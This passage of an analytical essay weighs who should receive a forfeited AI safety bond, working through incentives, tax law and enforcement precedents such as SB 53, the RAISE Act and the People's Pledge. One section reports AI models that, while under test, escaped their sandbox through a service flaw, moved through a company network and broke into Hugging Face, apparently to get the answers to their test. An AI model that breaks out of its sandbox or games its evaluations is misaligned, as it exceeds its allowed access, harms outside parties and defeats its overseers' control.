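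Employees can make *a* negative by acting on their dislike. If the payment drove out researchers who would cost $50 million to replace, *a* would be −0.1. But some of those researchers might have left anyway because of the breach, and the cost of replacing them doesn't depend on who receives the payment.

The people who decide on the release are a more interesting case, because they bear only a small part of the financial loss. Take a founder who owns 2% of the developer. The forfeit costs the founder $10 million, but the disliked cause receives the full $500 million. If *k* is the founder's stake in the company and *b* is the founder's personal sympathy for the recipient, the founder's own loss is

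$$F(k - b).$$

With *b* at −0.02, the founder would give up $10 million to keep $500 million away from the cause. Adding this to the founder's personal loss doubles it to $20 million. Early release is worth $4 million to the founder, which is 2% of $200 million. If the founder thinks a breach has a 30% chance of ending in payment, a forfeit to a stranger would be expected to cost the founder $3 million, so the founder releases the model. A forfeit to the disliked cause would be expected to cost $6 million, so the founder waits for the filter.

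This seems to me the best argument for an anti-charity in a corporate bond, because a neutral bond would have to be $1 billion to have the same effect on the founder.

Paying a forfeited bond to a cause the developer dislikes only works if the decision-makers hold strong views and are rich enough to act on them, since a salaried executive would not give up $10 million to thwart a political opponent. It also assumes that they dislike the payment more as the sum grows. Safety+Health's *Money talks when it comes to losing weight, experts say* reports that the stakes in Lesser's data averaged only $8 to $10 a week.

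Outsiders also have to believe that the developer dislikes the cause. A dieter on stickK who names a cause they secretly like undermines only their own commitment, but a developer could gain by naming a cause that its founders secretly favour. Even a sincere choice can lose its deterrent effect if the founders leave or change their politics before the bond ends.

### What a board could agree to

Directors would have to justify the bond to shareholders. Many American developers are Delaware corporations, and Delaware courts rarely second-guess directors who inform themselves, act in good faith and have no conflict of interest. A board could reasonably decide that a $500 million bond would win over customers, insurers or regulators, but it would have more trouble explaining why the money should go to an enemy. With *a* at −0.2, forfeiting $600 million to a stranger would be as bad for the company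 as forfeiting $500 million to an enemy. Tying up the extra $100 million for a year might cost the company $5 million to $10 million.

Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside profit. This duty makes a safety bond easier to defend in general, but it makes an anti-charity harder to defend if the directors believe the cause harms the public. In Britain, a company needs its shareholders' approval for political donations above £5,000 a year.

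Beeminder objects to anti-charities on similar grounds. It accepts that they can motivate people but describes them as "actively harming the world", and points out that people also work to avoid paying a harmless third party. A defender of anti-charities could answer that a good bond is rarely forfeited. If the developer has a 2% chance of forfeiting, the expected payment to the cause is only $10 million. Still, if the developer does forfeit the bond, the public gets both an unfiltered model and a well-funded campaign for something the developer considers harmful.

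To limit the damage, the bond's terms could restrict how the recipient uses the money. In one of Gershon and Fridman's experiments, the donations could pay only for administrative costs such as a website, and most participants still refused to add a dollar to the opposing side's donation. But the restriction would achieve little, because a cause whose administrative costs are covered can spend more of its other money on campaigning.

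### An opposing political committee

AI companies already have well-funded political opponents. Leading the Future, a super PAC that prefers light national rules to state regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. If Anthropic named Leading the Future to receive its forfeited bond, outsiders would have good reason to believe it disliked the choice.

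If forfeits went to causes developers dislike, the developers that most want safety rules would be the ones putting those rules at risk. If Anthropic forfeited its bond, Leading the Future would receive several times its initial funding to campaign against the kind of rules Anthropic supports. A developer that opposed regulation would name a group like Public First Action, so its forfeit would pay for campaigns in favour of safeguards.

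A developer that cares only about political results can also limit how much such a payment hurts it. If each dollar it spends cancels a dollar of the committee's spending, it can undo the whole $500 million payment by spending another $500 million. Its sympathy therefore can't fall below −1, and its loss can't exceed $1 billion. American law may rule out the payment altogether, because federal contractors can't contribute to super PACs and several leading developers have had federal contracts. Paying a nonprofit instead might avoid that ban.

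As a claimant, the committee would have no goodwill to lose and might enjoy embarrassing the developer. But a committee that thinks AI rules are excessive has no particular wish to see the filter in place, so it would probably be glad to sell permission for an early release. Super PACs must disclose their receipts, so a direct payment would be hard to hide, but the developer could route the money through a nonprofit that keeps its donors secret.

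### A campaign to halt AI development

PauseAI, an activist group founded in 2023, campaigns for an international agreement to pause the development of the most powerful AI systems. Paying such a group could hurt shareholders as well as founders. If $500 million of campaigning raised the chance of a halt by one percentage point, and a halt would cost the developer $200 billion, the expected damage would be $2 billion. That is four times the amount spent, so the sympathy *a* would be −4. Nobody knows whether the money would buy that much influence, and the developer could lobby against the campaign. If each dollar of lobbying cancelled a dollar of campaigning, *a* would again be no lower than −1.

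Even at −1, the group would be hard to buy off. It would accept no less than $290 million for a waiver after a breach, and the developer would pay no more than $305 million. If the group also valued punishing the breach at more than $15 million, no deal would be possible. The group would also find it awkward to sell permission in advance, because it would have to explain to its supporters why it had taken money to let a dangerous model out.

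However, a group that wants to halt AI development objects to the release even with the filter. It would have almost as much reason to pursue a developer that kept its promise as one that broke it. With legal costs of $10 million and no goodwill to lose, the group would profit on average from a false claim if its chance of winning exceeded 2%, compared with 6% for the recipient that feared retaliation. If the chance were 10%, an honest developer would face an expected loss of $110 million, including its own legal costs. Breaking the promise would still cost it far more, at $610 million, but few developers would sign a bond that could cost them so much even if they kept their promise. The promise would need very clear wording, and the group should have to pay the developer's legal costs if its claim failed.

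The group would have mixed motives before a breach as well. A week before the release, an employee might tell the group that the outside team had never properly tested the filter. The group could warn the public, which might delay one model by a month, or it could say nothing, let the release go ahead and collect $500 million for its campaign to stop all such models.

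## Paying a government

Companies that break the law usually pay their fines to a government, and a developer could also name a government as the recipient of its safety bond. This would cost the developer about as much as paying a stranger, since a state that received $500 million would mostly spend it on things like schools and roads. Tax law could add to the loss, because American companies generally can't deduct what they pay a government over a violation of law but can often deduct a payment to a private claimant. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, deducting $500 million would save $105 million. The tax difference matters only if breaking the promise also breaks a law, which it now can in California.

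A government's decision to press the claim is harder to predict. The treasury receives the money, but a different office, such as a state attorney general's, decides whether to sue. For that office, *s* is the share of the forfeit that reaches the office itself, which can be zero even when the state gets the whole $500 million. When *s* is zero, the office files only if *v*, the value it places on enforcement, exceeds the $30 million cost of a claim. An attorney general may well value enforcement that highly, because it protects the public and impresses voters.

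Federal law generally requires officials to deposit money they receive for the government in the Treasury, so a federal safety agency named as the recipient could not spend the forfeited money unless Congress had authorized it to.

### Penalties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, California can already punish a developer for breaking its own safety promises. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They can still rewrite it, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

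Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law), a developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A similar rule in New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Section 1427* (New York State Senate, 2026) sets the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and gives private parties no right to sue.

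Neither penalty section specifies where the money goes. In both states, money that no law assigns elsewhere normally goes into the general fund, so the attorney general's office would get none of it directly. New York also has a steadier source of funding for oversight, which doesn't depend on anyone breaking the law. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a state office and pay a "required share".

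Both states cut the penalties before they took effect. An earlier version of California's bill set the maximum at $10 million. New York's maximum had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that SB 53's framework rule covers. If releasing a model early is worth $200 million, the state would have to prove more than 200 violations for the penalties to exceed the developer's gain. A $500 million bond would therefore add much to the deterrent, even with the same attorney general enforcing it.

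### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models found an unknown flaw in the only service connecting their test environment to the outside. They moved through OpenAI's network until they reached a machine with internet access, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to their test. Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI had linked it to OpenAI's own testing.

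California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in an environment with known kinds of weakness and too little oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies while assuring the public that it had strong safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

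Bonta sued OpenAI under two older laws. California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that endangers the community. He wants civil penalties and a court order making OpenAI change its practices. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he challenges.

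OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told Boone that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. As of early December, no court has tested the allegations.

The complaint's caption does not list SB 53 among the laws Bonta is suing under. The attack fell outside that law's duty to report safety incidents. Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told legislators in August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A July 2025 version of the bill might have covered it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described that version as applying to a loss of control that damaged money or property, but the final law requires death or bodily injury.

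SB 53 also requires developers to follow their published frameworks, and that rule might still have supported a claim if the policies OpenAI allegedly broke were in its framework. But Bonta had good reasons to prefer the older laws. Under them, he doesn't have to tie each failing to the wording of a framework OpenAI wrote, and the potential penalties are much larger.

### Money or public alarm

The Unfair Competition Law sets a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 17206*. Courts have a lot of freedom in deciding what counts as one violation, so the possible penalties for OpenAI vary enormously with the method of counting. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

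| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each time OpenAI lost control of its agents | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $1.75 million |
| Each action in the attack | 17,000 | $42.5 million |
| Each Californian misled about safety (a made-up number) | 1 million | $2.5 billion |

When the Attorney General wins such a case, half of the penalty goes to the county where the court entered judgment and half to the state. Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023) gives the same split for penalties against companies that violate an injunction. The state's half of an ordinary penalty goes into a special fund, which the Attorney General can spend on consumer-protection cases once the legislature approves. The office therefore has some financial interest in winning, and *s* is at most 50%.

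The legislature can shrink that share by cutting the office's regular budget. If it cut 80 cents for every dollar in the fund, the office would in effect keep 10% of the penalty, which barely covers the costs of a claim in the running example.

Public alarm explains the states' actions better than the prospect of money does. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues, all Republicans, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive. They told the company to preserve evidence and to stop testing its models on advanced attacks until it could show it could do so responsibly. They warned that OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws but didn't ask for money. Alabama then opened its own investigation, as Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported.

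Bonta, a Democrat, announced his investigation in September and had served a subpoena on OpenAI by the end of the month (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). At the press conference for the lawsuit, he talked about public safety. "Whether it's a car or a toy," he said, companies shouldn't build or test dangerous things without proper safeguards (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026). Officials rarely say they are suing for the money, so his words are weak evidence of his motive. But politicians from both parties reacted within weeks, before anyone could have known how much a case might bring in.

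Less dramatic breaches might get much less attention. When a watchdog complained in February that OpenAI had broken SB 53, the Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) only that it was committed to enforcing state law. At the August hearing, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

This is a problem for the bond in the running example, because releasing a model without a properly tested filter may not cause visible harm for months. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a public scandal before the bond expires. If the attorney general files a claim 90% of the time after a scandal and 10% of the time otherwise, the overall chance of a claim is 26%. With *p* at 0.6, the developer expects to lose $78 million by breaking its promise but gains $200 million by releasing the model early, so it releases early. The bond would deter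 it only if the chance of a scandal exceeded about 71%.

A state has a big advantage over a charity or an activist group because it can demand documents before it sues. Those documents could reveal a badly tested filter even if no employee came forward. Subpoenas don't always work quickly, though. The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of answering them with little more than public information, its own blog posts and redacted messages.

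An attorney general may also settle for too little. If the office gets little of the forfeit, it has little reason to insist on the full $500 million. The developer could offer to install the filter, hire an auditor and pay $50 million, and the attorney general could announce this as a victory for public safety. But the filter would cost the developer almost nothing extra by then, because it only wanted to release the model a few months early.

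### Fines that nobody collects

American robocall enforcement is an extreme case of a government failing to collect what it is owed. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had imposed $208.4 million in robocall fines since 2015 and collected $6,790, or about one dollar in every 31,000. The Federal Trade Commission had collected $121 million of the $1.5 billion it had won in such cases since 2004, or about 8%.

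Part of the explanation is that the FCC can impose a fine but can't sue to collect it. If the robocaller doesn't pay, the FCC has to refer the case to the Justice Department, whose lawyers have other priorities. The money would go to the Treasury, so neither office would gain financially from collecting it.

However, many robocallers were also small, foreign or broke, and could not have paid $100 million however hard the government pursued them. An AI developer that has put $500 million in trust can't hide the money or spend it before the judge rules. The robocall figures are therefore better evidence that a bond needs an upfront deposit than that a state would fail to file a claim. They are still a reason to avoid a bond that requires one agency to find the breach and another to pursue it.

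### Revenue that depends on the company

A government can also come to depend on money from the company it is supposed to punish. In 1998, the largest tobacco companies settled lawsuits brought by 46 American states over the cost of treating smokers. They agreed to pay the states about $206 billion over 25 years, and to keep paying after that. The payments rise and fall with cigarette sales, so the states lose money when people stop smoking. Many states have borrowed against the future payments.

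Much of the money went to ordinary government spending. The Government Accountability Office (2007) found that between 2000 and 2005 the states allocated about 30% of it to health care, 23% to budget shortfalls and only 3.5% to tobacco control.

The conflict of interest became obvious in 2003, when an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes. To stop the plaintiffs from collecting while it appealed, the company had to post an appeal bond, which the judge set at $12 billion. Philip Morris warned that the bond could bankrupt it and prevent it from paying the states $2.6 billion that April. More than 30 state attorneys general then supported a smaller bond. The judge reduced it to $6.8 billion, mostly as a company note. The Illinois Supreme Court threw out the whole award in 2005.

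Some state legislatures had already capped appeal bonds, and many more did so afterwards. Altria, which owns Philip Morris, has reported that 47 states limit these bonds or don't require one. Some caps protect every defendant, and business groups had their own reasons to lobby for them. But California's cap of $150 million applies specifically to companies that signed the tobacco settlement and their affiliates, which makes the state's motive clear.

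A single $500 million forfeit would not create this kind of dependence. It is about 0.2% of what California's general fund spends in a year, and once the state has the money, it no longer needs the developer to stay financially healthy. A forfeit paid in yearly instalments or in the developer's own shares would be more dangerous, because the state would lose money if it later shut down a product or imposed a costly safety rule.

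California also depends on AI companies for tax revenue from their employees' salaries and share sales, and no bond can change that. A developer could threaten to move jobs to another state if the attorney general pressed a claim. The lost revenue would count toward *r*, the cost of losing the developer's goodwill, which for a state could easily exceed the forfeit. The governor and legislature would bear most of that cost, and they control the attorney general's budget.

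### Agencies that keep what they seize

Giving the enforcing office a larger share would make it less likely to be indifferent, but could also cause too much enforcement. The best evidence comes from civil forfeiture, in which American police take property they suspect is connected to crime, often without the owner being convicted. Some states let police keep most of the proceeds, and others send the money elsewhere.

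Mast, Benson and Rasmussen (2000), in *Entrepreneurial Police and Drug Enforcement Policy*, compared police departments under different rules and found that letting police keep seized assets raised the drug arrest rate by about 18% and drug arrests as a share of all arrests by about 20%. States that let police keep the money may differ in other ways, so this comparison can't settle what caused the extra arrests.

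*Finders Keepers*, by Baicker and Jacobson (2007), found that local governments responded to seizures by cutting their other spending on the police, which took back part of the reward. Police seized more where their governments took back less. An attorney general enforcing a safety bond may likewise be motivated by what the office keeps after any budget cuts, rather than by the share written into the contract.

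*To Serve and Collect* (Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok, 2019) reports a similar pattern. When local governments ran deficits, arrests of Black and Hispanic people for drug offences rose in places where officials could easily keep forfeiture revenue, but arrests of white people did not rise in the same way. This is worrying because a budget deficit is not a sign that more people are breaking the law.

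*The Effects of Asset Forfeiture on Policing* (Kelly and Kole, 2016) followed police agencies over time and found that they responded only slightly to forfeiture revenue. The evidence as a whole suggests that agencies respond to money, but it doesn't reliably show how strongly.

An AI developer is also much better able to defend itself than the typical owner of a seized car. Many owners abandon seized property because a lawyer would cost more than the property is worth. A developer facing a $500 million claim would hire excellent lawyers, and an independent judge would have to find a breach.

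A larger share would still make false claims more tempting, as it would for any claimant. If the office had a 10% chance of winning, no goodwill to lose and a 50% share, it would gain $15 million on average from a false claim. With no share, it would lose its $10 million in legal costs, so it would need a political reason to file.

### A bond as political leverage

Governments have many political reasons to pressure AI companies, and they already have other ways to do it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until 1 July. Lawfare described the episode in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which argued that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although the president's executive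 order on AI testing that month disclaimed any licensing requirement.

Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. The order shows how quickly the government can use this broad power against a single developer, whether or not its concerns about the models were justified. By comparison, forfeiting a $500 million bond would be a fairly modest threat to a developer that can lose its best products for 19 days.

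A bond could still add to the government's leverage, particularly if it were vaguely worded. Even a developer that has kept its promise would give up as much as $60 million to avoid a false claim with a 10% chance of success. An official could privately offer to drop the claim if the developer gave the government cheaper access to its models or stopped opposing a bill.

If the developer really had broken its promise, the official could ask for much more, because a waiver would be worth up to $310 million to the developer. The official's office might get none of the forfeit even if it were collected. The state could end up trading the waiver for a favourable contract or a political ally, leaving the public with the unfiltered model.

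American courts offer some protection. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials can't use their regulatory power to coerce companies into punishing speech the officials dislike. The National Rifle Association had accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to stop doing business with it. A developer could bring a similar case if an official threatened its bond because of its political views. But it would need evidence of the threat, and might not want to sue a government that regulates and buys its products.

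A state that is owed the forfeited bond may also face pressure to drop its claim. A December 2025 executive order told the federal government to challenge state AI laws that it considered "onerous". According to the law firm Alston & Bird, states with such laws could also lose certain federal broadband funds, which help pay for workforce training and 911 networks, among other things. If the federal government wanted a developer to release its model quickly, it could similarly threaten to withhold a state's funding unless the state's attorney general dropped the claim.

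The government's role determines how much of this leverage a bond creates. A government that holds the money, alleges the breach and chooses the judge could threaten the developer almost at will. If an independent trustee holds the money and the promise is specific, an official has much less to bargain with. A government that can't file or withdraw a claim, and only receives the money after someone else has proved a breach, has almost nothing to threaten the developer with, but it also can't make sure that anyone files.

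## Paying a charity

A charity can't regulate the developer, so it can't use the bond as political leverage the way a government can. If a developer could choose the recipient, it would also most likely choose a charity, just as nearly everyone in Brimhall and colleagues' letter-finding experiment chose an organisation they supported.

The drawback is that paying such an organisation hurts the developer less. Suppose the developer names a children's hospital. Its leaders value each dollar the hospital gets at 10 cents because they want sick children to recover, and at another 10 cents because the payment makes the company look good. The sympathy *a* is then 0.2, and forfeiting $500 million feels like losing $400 million. Since early release is worth $200 million, the developer waits for the filter only if it thinks a breach has more than a 50% chance of ending in payment. If the recipient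 were a stranger, the threshold would be 40%.

A developer's mild liking for the charity may not matter much, since dieters on stickK reported doing about as well with a charity as with an anti-charity. Planned gifts are a bigger worry. If the developer was already going to give the hospital $50 million a year for the next four years, it can cancel those gifts after the forfeit. The developer then loses only $300 million overall, and the hospital gains only that much. Naming a charity that the developer has never supported avoids most of this problem.

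### Gift, expense or fine

The tax bill depends on how American law classes the forfeit. Under a recent change by Congress, a corporation can deduct its gifts in tax years beginning after 2025 only to the extent that they total more than 1% of its taxable income, according to *Navigating the New 1 Percent Floor On Corporate Charitable Deductions* (Quesenberry and Tucker, 2025). There is also a ceiling of 10% of taxable income, according to *New Limitations on Charitable Deductions Take Effect in 2026* (Greenberg Traurig, 2025). For a developer with $5 billion of taxable income and no other gifts, a $500 million forfeit would have these effects at the federal rate of 21%.

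| Treatment of the forfeit | Amount deductible | Tax saved |
|---|---|---|
| Gift to charity | $450 million | $94.5 million |
| Business expense | $500 million | $105 million |
| Fine for breaking a law | Nothing | Nothing |

The first two rows differ more for a less profitable company. If the developer had $1 billion of taxable income, it could deduct all of a business expense in the first year, but only $90 million of a gift. It could carry the amount of the gift above the ceiling forward for up to five years.

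Bloomberg Government's *New Corporate Charitable Donation Rule Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) suggests that companies should now check whether payments they used to call gifts could count as business expenses. A forfeit probably could, because the developer would be paying because a contract required it, not out of generosity, and it presumably offered the bond to win over customers or insurers. The tax authority might still argue that the developer was being generous when it promised the money to a charity.

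A forfeit paid to a charity is less likely to count as a fine, because the charity is not a government and no government would have ordered the payment. EY's *Tobacco company may deduct, as a business expense* (2022) describes a federal court decision that let Altria deduct punitive damages it had paid to Oregon, which had a right under state law to a share of the damages in a private lawsuit. EY takes from the case the general lesson to look at the origin of the liability, which for a safety bond would be a private promise. Even some payments to a state under an agreement have been deductible. In *S & B Restaurant, Inc. v. Commissioner* (1980), the United States Tax Court let a restaurant that discharged sewage deduct its monthly payments to Pennsylvania's Clean Water Fund, although Congress has since tightened the law.

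The developer could lose the deduction if it used the forfeit to reduce a fine, for example by persuading California to lower a penalty because it had already paid a charity. Allied Chemical faced a large fine for pollution in Virginia, and the judge indicated that he might lower it if the company did something about the harm. The company set up an environmental endowment and gave it $8 million, and the judge cut the fine by about the same amount, according to The Tax Adviser's *Tax Clinic*. A federal appeals court held that the $8 million was in substance a fine (Environmental Law Reporter, 1995).

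The deduction weakens the bond less than the table suggests, because the developer also pays tax on what it earns from early release. After tax, $200 million of extra profit leaves $158 million, and a deductible forfeit costs $395 million. The forfeit is two and a half times the gain, the same as before tax. A fine that the developer can't deduct would be more than three times the gain. A bond could have the same effect if it required the developer to promise not to deduct the payment. The US Securities and Exchange Commission routinely requires such a promise from companies that settle with it.

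### Why charities rarely sue their donors

The hospital may have a right to the money but be unwilling to insist on it. Charities face this problem whenever a donor breaks a pledge, and the law gives them little help. In 1927 New York's highest court made the estate of Mary Yates Johnston pay Allegheny College the rest of a $5,000 pledge, which she had withdrawn before her death. But in 1989 Massachusetts's highest court refused to enforce a dying man's promise of $25,000 to a synagogue because the synagogue had given nothing in return, even though it had put the money in its budget.

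Both of these charities were suing an estate. A dead donor won't give again, so *r*, the goodwill a claimant loses by filing, is small. A charity hopes for another gift from a living donor, and other donors may be watching how it behaves. In 2006 Oracle founder Larry Ellison dropped a planned $115 million gift to Harvard, and Harvard did not sue.

Political groups have the same reason not to sue over unpaid pledges. A super PAC that took its biggest donors to court would have trouble finding new ones. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife promised $50 million to Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposes strict AI rules. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that they paid $25 million and then stopped after a public backlash.

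These examples probably overstate how reluctant a charity would be to claim a safety bond. The money would already be in trust, so the hospital would only have to ask the judge for a certificate of breach. It would also have a lot to gain. If it had a 60% chance of winning the whole $500 million and would spend $10 million on legal costs, filing would be worthwhile unless it lost more than $290 million in donations as a result. Few charities get that much from one company. But if the hospital were due only 5% of the bond, losing more than $5 million in donations would be enough to deter it.

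Ignorance is a more likely reason for a charity to stay silent. A children's hospital, for example, would not know whether an outside team really tried to bypass a biological weapons filter, and nobody on its staff is paid to find out.

A well-liked charity also makes a waiver easy to hide. The developer could give the hospital $290 million for a new building, and the hospital could quietly decide that the evidence of a breach was too weak. People expect companies to give to hospitals, so the gift would raise fewer questions than a payment to a political opponent. The trustees have a legal duty to look after the hospital's assets, and a state attorney general could in principle challenge the decision, but only after learning about the breach.

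### The People's Pledge

A contract from American politics shows that a penalty paid to a charity can work without the charity doing anything. In January 2012 Scott Brown, a Republican senator from Massachusetts, and his Democratic challenger, Elizabeth Warren, signed the People's Pledge to keep outside groups from advertising in their race. If a group ran television, radio or online advertisements that helped one candidate, that candidate's campaign had to pay half their cost to a charity of the opponent's choice. *Contracting Around Citizens United* is the main account of the pledge, written by Sitaraman (2014), who was Warren's policy director when the campaigns drafted it.

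Brown paid twice, both times for advertisements he hadn't bought. In early March a small group ran online advertisements supporting him. His campaign asked it to stop and agreed to pay $327, and Warren chose the Autism Consortium to receive the money. Later that month the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry group, ran advertising that praised Brown's position on oil taxes. Warren's campaign demanded payment at once. Brown's campaign argued that the pledge didn't cover advertisements about issues, but agreed to pay almost $35,000.

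The rival campaign did most of the watching, with help from reporters. Neither needed inside information, because political advertisements are public and television stations keep open records of who bought them. The oil group had announced its campaign in a press release. When a banking group said in August that it might run advertisements against Warren, she wrote to the group and called on Brown to tell it to stay away. The group stayed out of the race.

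No outside group broke the pledge after March. Outside groups accounted for 9% of all spending in the race, compared with 62% in Virginia's Senate race, 47% in Ohio's and 64% in Wisconsin's. Brown and Warren were unusually good at raising their own money, so the pledge wasn't the only reason for the difference. Some outside money also went to activities the pledge didn't cover, such as recorded phone calls to voters paid for by Crossroads GPS, a conservative group.

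Sitaraman gives two main reasons why the pledge held. An outside group that wanted to help Brown would have hurt him by advertising, because the penalty came out of his campaign's funds. And a candidate who refused to pay would have looked dishonest a few months before an election, with the opponent and the press eager to point it out. Neither campaign was likely to go to court, since a ruling might well have come after the vote. Before Warren picked the Autism Consortium, it probably couldn't have sued over a broken pledge, because the contract didn't name any charity.

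Brown even benefited from the payments. After the $327 penalty, his campaign ran a radio advertisement taking credit for the pledge, and one commentator thought the episode had improved his image. The publicity may well have been worth more than such a small penalty. A $500 million forfeit would bring a developer much less flattering publicity, since the developer itself would have released the unsafe model.

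Brown's two payments came to less than 0.05% of the $77 million the race cost. Sitaraman expects that a campaign would probably refuse to pay a penalty large enough to bankrupt it, and that voters might accept the excuse. AI developers also don't face voters, so enforcing a $500 million bond would take more than the threat of embarrassment.

An outsider could also have abused the pledge. Sitaraman imagines a group that pretends to support Brown and runs an advertisement praising him for an unpopular vote. Brown would lose votes and also have to pay a penalty for the advertisement. The nearest equivalent for an AI bond would be someone stealing the model and putting it online without the filter. The promise should therefore cover only releases by the developer.

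Brown's opponent, Warren, chose the charity after the breach, and this is the most useful feature for a safety bond. Brown couldn't send the money to a group he already supported, and Warren was the only person he could ask for a waiver in advance. The same rule would let a watchdog or a rival pick the charity once the judge had found a breach. The developer could fund the bond through a charitable trust, which doesn't have to name a particular charity. The state attorney general can generally enforce such a trust, so someone could protect the money before the charity was chosen.

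### Settlements that paid the defendant's friends

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone a company has harmed. If each person's share of a settlement would be tiny, the two sides sometimes agree to pay charities instead, so the defendant helps choose who gets the money. A judge has to approve the deal.

Google agreed to such a settlement after users accused it of revealing their search terms to the websites they visited. Of the $8.5 million Google would pay, more than $5 million was for six organisations working on internet privacy and more than $2 million was for the lawyers. The roughly 129 million users would get nothing. Some of the six organisations had received money from Google before, and some were at universities that the users' lawyers had attended. Ted Frank, who runs a nonprofit that challenges class-action settlements, took the case to the Supreme Court. In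 *Frank v. Gaos* (2019), the court sent it back without deciding whether the payments were proper, because it wasn't clear that the users had suffered an injury they could sue over. The two sides later reached a new settlement of $23 million that paid users directly.

Later in 2019, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia threw out the approval of another Google settlement, worth $5.5 million, in a case about tracking people's web browsing. It did so partly because the trial judge had not looked closely enough at the recipients' existing ties to Google and to the lawyers. Facebook had a closer tie to the recipient in an earlier privacy case. Its $9.5 million settlement created a new foundation with a Facebook representative on its three-person board.

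None of this proves that the charities did bad work or that Google controlled them. A company that cares about privacy research might fund the best groups before and after a lawsuit. But if Google would have given the same groups the same money anyway, the settlement cost it almost nothing. The lawyers had little reason to object, since their fees didn't depend on which charities got the rest.

An AI developer might have even closer ties to a charity. The OpenAI Foundation controls the company that runs OpenAI's business, and nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page from late 2026. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* adds that the foundation doesn't have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year. If OpenAI forfeited a bond to this foundation,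 *a* would be close to 1, and most of the people who had approved the release would decide how to spend the money.

The American Law Institute, which drafts influential summaries of American law, advises judges to reject a charity if a party's significant ties to it raise serious doubts about why it was chosen. A bond could apply a stricter rule and exclude any charity that has received money from the developer, its founders or its largest investors in the past five years. The developer's staff should not sit on the charity's board either.

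### Watchdogs that nobody pays

Frank's nonprofit challenges settlements because it thinks they are unfair. Some nonprofits pursue AI developers for similar reasons, with no prospect of collecting a penalty. Their share *s* is zero, so they act only if *v*, the value they place on enforcement, exceeds their costs.

The Midas Project, a small watchdog founded by Tyler Johnston, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Its first complaint, in February 2026, was about the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had put in its "high" risk category for cybersecurity (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project said that OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards against such a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

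OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of this ability. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker model had already led global rankings for completing tasks independently, and that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release.

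The second complaint was simpler. In May OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal obligations. The framework sets out risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had promised to assign each new model a tier from one to three in every category. The Midas Project pointed out in September that OpenAI had published no tiers for its next three releases, the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

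OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. It had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation of its approach to severe risks. The Midas Project objected that that framework doesn't assess loss of control. This complaint looks stronger than the first, which depends on how to read an ambiguous sentence, because anyone can check whether a published report contains a tier.

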